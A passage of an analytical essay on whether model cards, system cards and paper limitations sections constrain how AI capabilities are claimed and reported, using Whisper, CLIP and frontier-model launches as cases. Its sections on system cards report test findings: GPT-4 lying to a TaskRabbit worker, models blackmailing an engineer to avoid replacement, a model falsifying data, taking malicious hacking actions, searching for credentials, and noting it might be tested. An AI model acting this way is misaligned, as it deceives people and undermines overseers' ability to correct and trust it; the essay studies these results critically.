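Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd's figure for July was already higher. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and models reached 94% by September.

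These are large errors, but they don't support the broader claim that AI wasn't overhyped. Forecasts are about what AI will be able to do later, while most of the overclaims in earlier sections were about what a particular system could already do. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test in January, its maker implies 50% in the launch post, and forecasters expect 40% by December. If the December score is 90%, the forecasters expected too little, but the launch post was still an overclaim.

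The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, similarly concludes in *Beyond the AI Hype* that "genuine technological breakthroughs and speculative hype coexist". The two may even be connected. Bowman argued that when impressive benchmark scores keep leading to disappointing products, it is rational to distrust the next impressive score. Readers may then dismiss a real result. They may also do so if people keep citing negative results after the tools have changed, even carefully limited ones such as METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

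## Do model cards limit how models are used and described?

Researchers often write down the limits of a result, but many people who repeat the claim never see them. A model card is meant to help by keeping the limits next to the model, where anyone who downloads it can read them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Its nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, worried that people choosing a trained model had no way to find out where it failed. For example, researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use.

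### The nine sections

A card was supposed to take up one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What the developer reports | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, version, type, licence | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and out-of-scope uses | Cartoon smiles and finding happy photos; not for detecting emotion |
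| Factors | People, equipment and surroundings that may change performance | Results given by age and gender, but not by race, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, with 95% intervals |
| Evaluation data | Which test data, and why | Photos of celebrities, as a proof of concept |
| Training data | The same, or a minimum if the data are secret | More photos from the same collection |
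| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Many of the older men it labelled as smiling were not |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken to reduce them | Public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in testing, further advice | No data on skin type |

The second row limits claims most directly. The people who labelled the training photos recorded whether someone was smiling, not whether they were happy, so a company that used the model to measure customers' moods would be relying on an ability nobody had tested.

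Mitchell and colleagues expected cards to work by informing decisions. A software company would read the intended uses before building a product, an organisation would compare cards before adopting a model, and someone harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. They based the warnings about out-of-scope uses on food and toy labels, and suggested wording such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Cards can only work this way if the developer tests honestly and the person choosing the model reads the results and cares about them. A patient or job applicant affected by the model usually won't see the card.

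In their proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and left the question of how people interpret and use the information to later research.

Cards might also work by making developers test their models before release. The paper's other example is a card for a program that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. But users had already noticed the problem and the developers had worked on it, so the example shows what a card could have caught.

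### What developers write

By 2022 cards were common on Hugging Face, but most lacked the sections that would limit claims about the model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, looked at 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them. They used keywords to detect the sections in each card. Training sections appeared in 74.3% of cards, limitations sections in 17.4%, evaluation sections in 15.4% and environmental impact sections in 2%. Software had filled in most of the environmental sections. Only about 7% of all 74,970 models had a card with a limitations section.

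Limitations sections were more common for popular models, appearing in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded. But only 8.1% of the sections on uses covered misuse or out-of-scope use.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked 100 Hugging Face model cards for 11 topics and graded each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, and roughly 60% included out-of-scope uses. The samples and definitions differ too much from those used in 2022 to establish whether this is the improvement it appears to be. They also found 947 different section names, with information about use under 97 of them. Someone comparing two models may have to look for the same warning under different headings, and a keyword search like the one Liang and colleagues used will probably miss some warnings.

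Separately, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results, although the Future of Life Institute gave the company a failing grade in its 2026 safety index. The two results are compatible because the 80% measures disclosure, and a developer can disclose a great deal about a risky model.

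In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters are publicly available) had a card by January 2026. Of these cards, 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 models came with an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do. More than 60% of the models had a permissive open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use the model. If a developer discourages a use in the card but allows it in the licence, a user who goes ahead breaks no binding rule.

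Chae and colleagues want developers to write use restrictions into licences, though they leave open whether this would reduce misuse. They also consider a general objection to disclosure, that people tend to ignore nutrition labels and privacy notices. They answer that model card readers are technically capable. That is probably true, but capable readers can understand a warning and still decide that it doesn't apply to them.

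### Cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team left 92 similar models alone and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{new card}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{no new card}}$$

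In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and by 2.4% without, so the estimated effect was about zero. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% with new cards (95% interval about 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. Quoting only the 29% leaves out the larger batch, which showed almost no effect.

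Even a reliable increase in downloads would measure adoption, not whether cards limit use. A good warning might lower downloads, since some people would read it and pick another model. To find out whether cards limit how people use models, researchers would have to track what people did with the models after downloading them.

### Whisper's card and its launch post

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The launch post, *Introducing Whisper* (2022), claims that it "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". OpenAI is more guarded in the model card, where it warns that transcripts may include text nobody spoke, recommends "against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", and urges developers to test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

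The post and the card don't contradict each other, because a system can make few errors on average and still occasionally invent a sentence. But people who read only the post learn about the average error rate and not about the invented sentences. In the post, OpenAI links to the card but states no limit on use, and says it hopes developers will add voice interfaces to "a much wider set of applications". OpenAI passes the first question of the constraint test, whether the speaker kept to the limit, only in the narrow sense that the post doesn't recommend Whisper for high-risk work.

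Reports did not always keep the limits on a claim. In its launch post, OpenAI compared Whisper with people only on English speech recognition. The Decoder kept that limit, but ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out Open-Source Speech Recognition System* (2022) reported that Whisper could recognise *and translate* audio at levels comparable to human abilities.

Microsoft restated the card's advice against high-risk uses in a weaker form. In the *openai-whisper-large* entry of its AI model catalogue, Microsoft tells customers to use Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI had recommended against using it there at all. A hospital's software team could follow Microsoft's advice and still go against OpenAI's.

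### Whisper in hospitals

Whether users acted within the limit became a public question in October 2024, when the Associated Press published its investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Burke and Schellmann reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. The tool transcribes medical visits and drafts the doctor's notes, and Nabla estimated that it had handled seven million visits.

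Burke and Schellmann cited a study that found 187 passages invented by Whisper in its transcripts of more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, a rate of about 1.4%. Nearly 40% of the inventions were harmful or concerning. One included a nonexistent medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Schellmann co-wrote the study, "Careless Whisper", according to the author list in Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*.

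The study tested Whisper itself, while Nabla had retrained its version on medical speech. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a bulletin from a security organisation for the health sector, warned readers not to assume that Nabla's product had the same flaws. The Associated Press article gives no example of an invented passage in a Nabla note. Outsiders would have struggled to find one, because Nabla erased the recordings.

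It isn't clear whether Nabla and its customers ignored the model card. Doctors base later treatment on their notes, so this was almost certainly a high-risk domain. But the card also tells developers to test the model for their own purpose and describes how to improve it with further training. Nabla says it did both.

### Did the warning change Nabla's product?

Nabla's reply offers some evidence that documented limits can change a product. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau wrote that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were "exactly why" the company spent three years and $5 million training its own model, using 7,000 hours of recorded medical visits. If that is right, the company read about a weakness and paid to fix it, which may be better for patients than avoiding Whisper.

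But Raison and Humeau work for Nabla and were defending it against bad publicity. They don't mention the card, and Nabla's engineers could have learned about hallucinations from using Whisper. Whisper had also been public for only about two years when Raison and Humeau wrote, so its limitations can't be why Nabla began a three-year project, though they may well have shaped the later part of it.

Raison and Humeau describe further safeguards. Software splits each draft note into single facts and checks them against the transcript and what is known about the patient, and the clinician then reviews the note. The check against the transcript should catch a fact that the note-writing model made up. It is less useful against the problem OpenAI had warned about, because an invented sentence in the transcript would seem to confirm the same sentence in the note. Catching that error depends heavily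 on the clinician's memory of the visit.

Nabla (2024) then ran its own model on the 187 recordings that had tripped Whisper. Human reviewers found no hallucinations, and the company called the model "immune" to the issues in the study. This is decent evidence that retraining fixed those particular failures. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's mistakes. Suppose Nabla's model invented text just as often as Whisper but on unrelated recordings. The chance of a clean result would be

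$$(1 - 0.0144)^{187} \approx 0.07$$

which is low but not negligible. A fresh sample of medical visits would have been a better test.

### OpenAI's defence and what followed

The last question in the constraint test is whether anyone corrected a breach. Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the investigation partly by citing the card. The spokesperson said that OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its paid service, whereas the card for the open version recommends against high-risk uses. OpenAI can cut off a paying customer, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. It acknowledged in the card that restricting a released model to its intended uses was impossible, and it released Whisper under the Apache licence.

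OpenAI's defence was accurate, since OpenAI had given the warning. But the card's only clear effect in this episode was to help OpenAI answer criticism. The claim about human-level accuracy was still in the launch post in October 2026, although the post carried a note that it dates from 2022 and a pointer to OpenAI's current audio products.

Nabla kept growing. In October 2024 it already claimed 45,000 clinicians, more than the Associated Press had reported. In July 2026 it released a dictation app that runs on a Mac and connects to Epic's medical-records software (Pennic, 2026, *Nabla Launches On-Device Clinical Dictation App Native to macOS*). The same month it replaced its chief executive as it looked to expand (Olsen, 2026, *Nabla names new CEO as AI scribe looks to scale*). In an October press release announcing a link to a medical search tool, Nabla (2026) called itself "one of the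 most widely adopted AI assistants in clinical care". This growth suggests that neither the card nor the bad publicity kept products like this out of hospitals. It doesn't show that clinicians are ignoring a danger, since they may have good reasons for choosing Nabla.

### CLIP

OpenAI set a far stricter limit for CLIP, a model from January 2021 that matches images with descriptions. In the *Model Card*, OpenAI declared every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not, and ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performed. OpenAI explained that each use needed its own tests because CLIP's performance varied with the categories it had to choose between.

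In August 2026 the page that carries this warning also showed 6,420,782 downloads in the past month. That figure doesn't measure breaches, because the card permits research and one program can download the model thousands of times. Still, some deployed uses are easy to trace. Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Stability AI and academic researchers released in 2022, interpreted prompts with the text-reading half of this same CLIP model, and Stability AI sold access to the generator. NVIDIA has offered CLIP in its catalogue for people to try, with a general warning that outputs may be inaccurate.

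Stable Diffusion went against the wording of the limit, but the reason for the limit barely applied to it because it doesn't classify images. A limit this broad covers many uses that are probably harmless, and developers who get used to ignoring it for those uses may also take the clause on surveillance less seriously.

Many developers may not have seen the limit in CLIP's model card. The original Stable Diffusion code downloads CLIP from Hugging Face automatically, so people who install Stable Diffusion never need to open the card. On the card itself, the instructions for loading the model come before the section on intended use.

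The out-of-scope clause has been copied more widely than it has visibly been followed. The developers of PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology images, repeated it word for word in a card on Hugging Face. They may have taken the limit seriously, or just started from OpenAI's text. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that deployed uses were "currently" out of scope, and the word was still there more than five years later.

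## Do system cards limit what companies and the press say?

OpenAI's card for Whisper describes a single model that anyone can download. The company runs its chatbots itself, and their behaviour also depends on hidden instructions, filters, search tools and monitoring. A system card covers the model and these other parts together. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, credits Meta with formalising the idea and compares a model on its own to an engine without a car. Meta used its cards to explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what people see. OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was closer to what frontier developers publish now. It listed possible dangers, what testers found before release and what OpenAI did in response.

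### How the cards grew

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) was 120 pages long, and its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) was 319. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 40,000 words. Much of the growth comes from questions that hardly arose in 2023, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested and whether its written reasoning reveals what it is doing. Google publishes a short model card and a separate safety report, which for Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long.

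The developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and decides what to include. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in GPT-4. The Astra card includes results from AISI and two companies, including some of the least flattering in the card. AISI reported that Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source projects, in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises. This fell to two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

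Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to evaluate Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But 41% of samples at one effort setting, and 51% at a higher one, included a statement that this might be a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, though a reader who saw only the 17 in 10,000 figure would probably have concluded much more.

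OpenAI also revises its cards after publication. The Astra card's change log had six entries within four weeks, including a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, some later models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, have only an addendum to an earlier card.

Longer cards still leave out basic facts about the tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited more than 100,000 published results from cards, leaderboards, papers and company blogs. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Some settings may be missing only from the databases that the audit used, not from the original reports. The essay *How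 Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes the more demanding standard that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

### Six claims from three companies

Launch posts make the same models sound better, or at least simpler. OpenAI's claims below come from *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a September notice on its developer forum. Anthropic's come from its July launch post for Opus 5 and its June post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google's capability claim is from Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*, and its safety claim is the title of Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

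| Claim | Launch wording | Card or safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, capability | "State-of-the-art performance" on HealthBench Pro | Highest score among five OpenAI models |
| Astra, safety | "The most intelligent and aligned model in the world" | "Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| Opus 5, capability | "Comes close to" Fable 5 | "Not more capable overall" than Fable 5 |
| Fable 5, safety | Misaligned behaviour expected to be similar to the "low" level of Mythos 5 | "Very low alignment risk", in the later Opus 5 card |
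| Argon, capability | A model for "cyber defense" | Cybersecurity assessed as a misuse risk |
| Argon, safety | Developed "responsibly and safely" | Separate findings for each danger, with key assumptions |

The claim about Astra's alignment changed most. The card's alignment section compares Astra with OpenAI's own earlier models, which is not evidence that Astra is better aligned than Anthropic's or Google's models. When AISI compared different companies' models in October, only Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more often than Astra. A claim about "the world" needs comparisons of this kind, though this was one narrow test, done after the launch.

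OpenAI repeated the slogan a week later in *GPT-6 Astra*, a post for business customers. It had already added several caveats to the card on 9 September, including that observing no failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. The card's opening summary now directs readers to these caveats. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a nearly identical summary on the company's main website, lacks the sentence directing readers to them.

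The health claim may well be true, but the card's table can't establish it, because it leaves out rival companies' models. OpenAI does explain in the card that longer answers can earn higher scores, and it adjusts Astra's score for length, from 68.2 to 64.7.

Both statements about Opus 5 are accurate, though each suits its readers. Buyers want to hear that a cheaper model comes close to the best one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses the comparison in a safety argument, because a model no more capable than one already on sale is less likely to create a new danger.

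Anthropic's June safety claim was the most carefully worded of the six. The company named the test behind it, an automated alignment assessment, and directed readers to the relevant section of the card. It called the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 "similar to that of Opus 4.8". But in AISI's October comparison, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8 did. Both findings can be true, since two models can misbehave at similar rates overall and still differ greatly on one kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic's June post also included a capability claim with no published evidence. The company wrote that a model trained by Mythos 5 had beaten one from a recent paper in *Science*, and that it intended to publish the results "in the coming months".

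In its announcement, Google described Argon's hacking skills by their most welcome use, "cyber defense." The term "misuse" in the safety report refers to much the same ability, because finding a flaw helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it.

The AGI claim quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) took most of the attention, according to The Next Web (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's safety overview, published the same day, doesn't use the term.

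### The worker and the CAPTCHA

The best-known story from the GPT-4 card concerns a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was investigating whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half-joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

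The exchange is good evidence that GPT-4 could think of a plausible lie when one served its task, but a single episode can't show how often it would do so. OpenAI also wrote in the card that the versions of GPT-4 that ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves, and that further training might change this.

Vice's headline in March 2023 was "GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be 'Vision-Impaired' Human". "Hired" suggests that the model ran the whole operation. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, read ARC's fuller notes that June and found much more human help than the card or the news reports had suggested. A researcher had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. The reporters had therefore repeated an omission already in the card.

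Fewer people heard the correction than the story. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari acknowledged that researchers set the goal, but used the episode as an example of a machine choosing how to reach it with considerable autonomy. GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself, so Harari's point holds for that step, but not for the whole plan.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

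Anthropic described its scenario more fully in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The model plays an assistant at an invented company and reads emails implying that a new AI will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Its instructions are to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails stated that the new AI shared its values, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

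Anthropic added that when Opus 4 had ethical options, such as writing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them. The company also said that the testers had removed those options, leaving the model to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. The 84% blackmail rate is therefore for one scenario that Anthropic designed to produce extreme behaviour.

TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both were worded as general statements about what happens when someone switches the model off, but the result came from one scenario. Neither headline mentioned that the company was fictional or that the model had no other way to avoid replacement, though both articles explained further down that the scenario left it few choices.

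Attributing the blackmail only to "Anthropic's new AI model" was also too narrow, because other models did it too. Anthropic had written that its earlier models also blackmailed in a noticeable share of runs. In June it published tests of 16 models from several companies in a similar scenario. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

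The follow-up study also made the rate harder to interpret. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that a low rate in an obviously artificial test would be poor reassurance, though it doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the behaviour, because belief wasn't randomly assigned. Anthropic reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

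Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised this field in July 2025 for relying on anecdotes and on words that attribute human motives to models. The criticism fits the CAPTCHA story better than the blackmail test, which at least had repeated runs and comparisons. But the word "blackmail" describes the message accurately, whatever produced it, and a more neutral word would probably have hidden something readers needed to know.

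### Google DeepMind's two statements

A company's safety report can also conflict with what its head tells a newspaper. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

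On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind and wrote the Argon launch posts. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu also credited it for the faster launch schedule but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

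The statements can partly be reconciled, because "end-to-end" refers to the whole research process. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI makes a tenth of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 10% faster. Staff who do that tenth would notice an enormous change, but a measure of overall progress might barely move. AI could also be contributing a lot to steady progress if research would otherwise have slowed as the problems got harder.

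The dates also differ. The October report was about Argon, and Google had released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the computing power used to develop future versions. Conditions may have changed in six weeks, but four variants of one model family don't necessarily mean that the underlying research has sped up.

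The causes are harder to reconcile. In October Google attributed Argon's unusually good score to computing power and organisation, but in November its chief called AI "a major factor" in recent gains. That wording leaves room for other factors, so he didn't flatly contradict the report. But people who read only the interview would probably conclude that AI had greatly accelerated Google's research, and the company had said six weeks earlier that it hadn't. Faisal's headline, that self-improvement "drove" the run of releases, goes a little further.

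### Late cards and a falling score

A card published weeks after a model's launch can't limit the launch coverage. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In between, Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. A spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Once they were published, critics quoted by Dataconomy said they contained too little detail to verify Google's safety commitments.

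The same spring, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The card's introduction says the model achieved "new state-of-the-art performance" across challenging benchmarks, the kind of claim a card ought to qualify. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven companies that July. It called Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical dangers highly detailed and Google DeepMind's moderately detailed, and found no such reporting for DeepSeek's R1.

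Google has since improved, and wrote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was including more essential information than before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's card 13 October 2026, the day of the general release, but Kavukcuoglu had announced the model two weeks earlier, so the first news stories still came before that date. California and the European Union now require some disclosure of this kind by law.

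The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Part of the 18-point drop in the average came from revised questions and the addition of companies such as xAI, which scored 14, but the researchers did conclude that earlier progress had reversed.

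Scores fell even though cards got longer. A card can have hundreds of pages about a model's behaviour and still omit details of training data, computing power and the model's effects after release, which the index also covers and companies often keep to themselves. In the Astra card's section on data and training, OpenAI describes the data in a single sentence, as "diverse datasets" that it had filtered.

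### When outsiders use the card

The first question of the constraint test is whether the speaker kept to the limit. Anthropic did well on this with the blackmail result, while OpenAI ignored its own comparison when it wrote "in the world". Reporters often included the limits in their articles but seldom in headlines. Most people can use a chatbot without opening its system card, and nobody appears to have studied whether users act within the card's limits.

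Some limits reach users through the product, without anyone having to read a warning. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask for approval, for example before a purchase. In adversarial workplace tests described in the Astra card, this policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These results are evidence that such built-in instructions can change what a model does.

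Cards have been more useful for the last question, whether anyone corrects a breach. Stein-Perlman used the companies' own reports to criticize their reassurances about biological weapons. Anyone who doubts that Astra is the most aligned model in the world can start with OpenAI's card, which includes AISI's findings and the categories in which Astra got worse. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, for instance, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol but more flags for searching for credentials.

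A card can also expose a practice that the company then changes. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that the company had limited how well Claude would help people build competing language models. Unlike Anthropic's other safeguards, these would not be visible to users. A reader quoted the passage that day in a Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a new safeguard, which hands such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that these safeguards no longer differed in nature from the others.

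The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that criticism prompted the change. Without the card, a customer who received deliberately weakened answers would have had little reason to suspect a policy and would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task.

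## Do limitations sections and caveats reach the news?

Many public claims about AI start in research papers. Some conferences now require authors to state the limits of their results, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will repeat them. Apple's 2025 paper on reasoning models had a careful limitations section, but neither its title nor *The Guardian*'s headline reflected it.

### What authors write when they have to

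According to *REAL ML* (2022), no major machine-learning venue yet required a limitations section, and researchers seemed to think admitting weaknesses carried a stigma. Within months, EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, made the section compulsory, and its sister conference ACL followed in 2023. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a Gemini model to sort the contents of these sections in 16,067 papers. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and all papers by EMNLP 2025.

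The limitations sections are short, with a median of 139 words in 2025. About two-thirds of them that year mentioned a limit on scope, typically that the team had tested only certain models or languages. Readers need this information to avoid applying a claim too broadly. The share in 2020 was about 30%, but that figure comes from the few authors who volunteered a section, so the two years aren't really comparable.

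Authors also soften the limitations they admit. When a limitation was followed directly by something other than another limitation, it was followed by a plan for future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the order had been random. The coding found no explicit limitation in the limitations sections of 90 papers from 2025. Some of these sections only listed extending the work beyond two settings as future work, leaving readers to infer that the study had covered just those two. Thaeprasit and colleagues looked only at limitations sections, so their study can't show whether authors who wrote one also narrowed the claims in their abstracts.

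NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist, which had 15 questions in 2024. The first is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and the second is whether the paper discusses its limitations. Under the guidelines, claims should also match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), NeurIPS rejects any paper without the checklist before review, and reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

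The form's weakness is that authors assess their own papers. The guidelines, which were still in use in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), warn that a "No" on the claims question "will not be perceived well by the reviewers", so an author who has overclaimed has an incentive to answer "Yes". Authors must justify the answer in a sentence or two, but the justification can be empty. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), it only repeats the question as a statement. This example shows that such an answer can satisfy the form, but not how common such answers are.

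Evidence that the checklist changes papers is limited. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered NeurIPS authors a tool that used GPT-4 to compare their checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% said they would revise their paper or answers, and 35 described specific changes. But the authors had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the survey measured what they intended to do. The researchers also found that they could make the tool more lenient by giving it invented justifications, so authors could make their checklists look better without changing their papers.

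### Scoring the main claim

A more direct approach is to compare each claim with the rest of the paper, ignoring the authors' assurances. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for 872 papers from NeurIPS and a similar conference, ICLR. Eight language models picked out 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that stated the authors' own claims, then searched the body of each paper for supporting text, tables and figures. The models scored every claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review. Adding the reviews raised the scores by only 0.03 on average.

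The researchers then trained a small model to predict the scores and gave it four versions of one claim, about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training. The evidence stayed the same:

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| The movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 |
| The representations move towards the origin, and more areas are now better defined | 0.2 |
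| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that they converge at the origin | 0.85 |

This is close to Li's debt formula, with a number in place of the unspecified rule ℓ. The number is still rough. Two researchers checked 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The sample includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, so it probably contains fewer disputed papers than usual. The score compares a claim only with the paper's own evidence, so a modest claim about a botched experiment can get a low score. James and colleagues want people to look more closely at papers with high scores, but warn against using the score to reject them.

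Authors may also be more careful in one part of a paper than in another. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was rated weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract and conclusion. No person checked the ratings, because Thelwall was studying how a language model interprets the text. If human readers interpret the text similarly, those who read only the abstract get a more confident version of the result than those who also read the discussion.

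### Caveats in health news

The best evidence on whether caveats reach the public comes from health news. Applying it to AI is an inference, and its reliability depends on why the health caveats reached the public.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases from journals and British universities with 1,250 news stories about the same research. The study looked for caveats on health advice and causal claims, such as a warning that people with high vitamin D may be healthier in general. Only about 15% of the releases included such a caveat.

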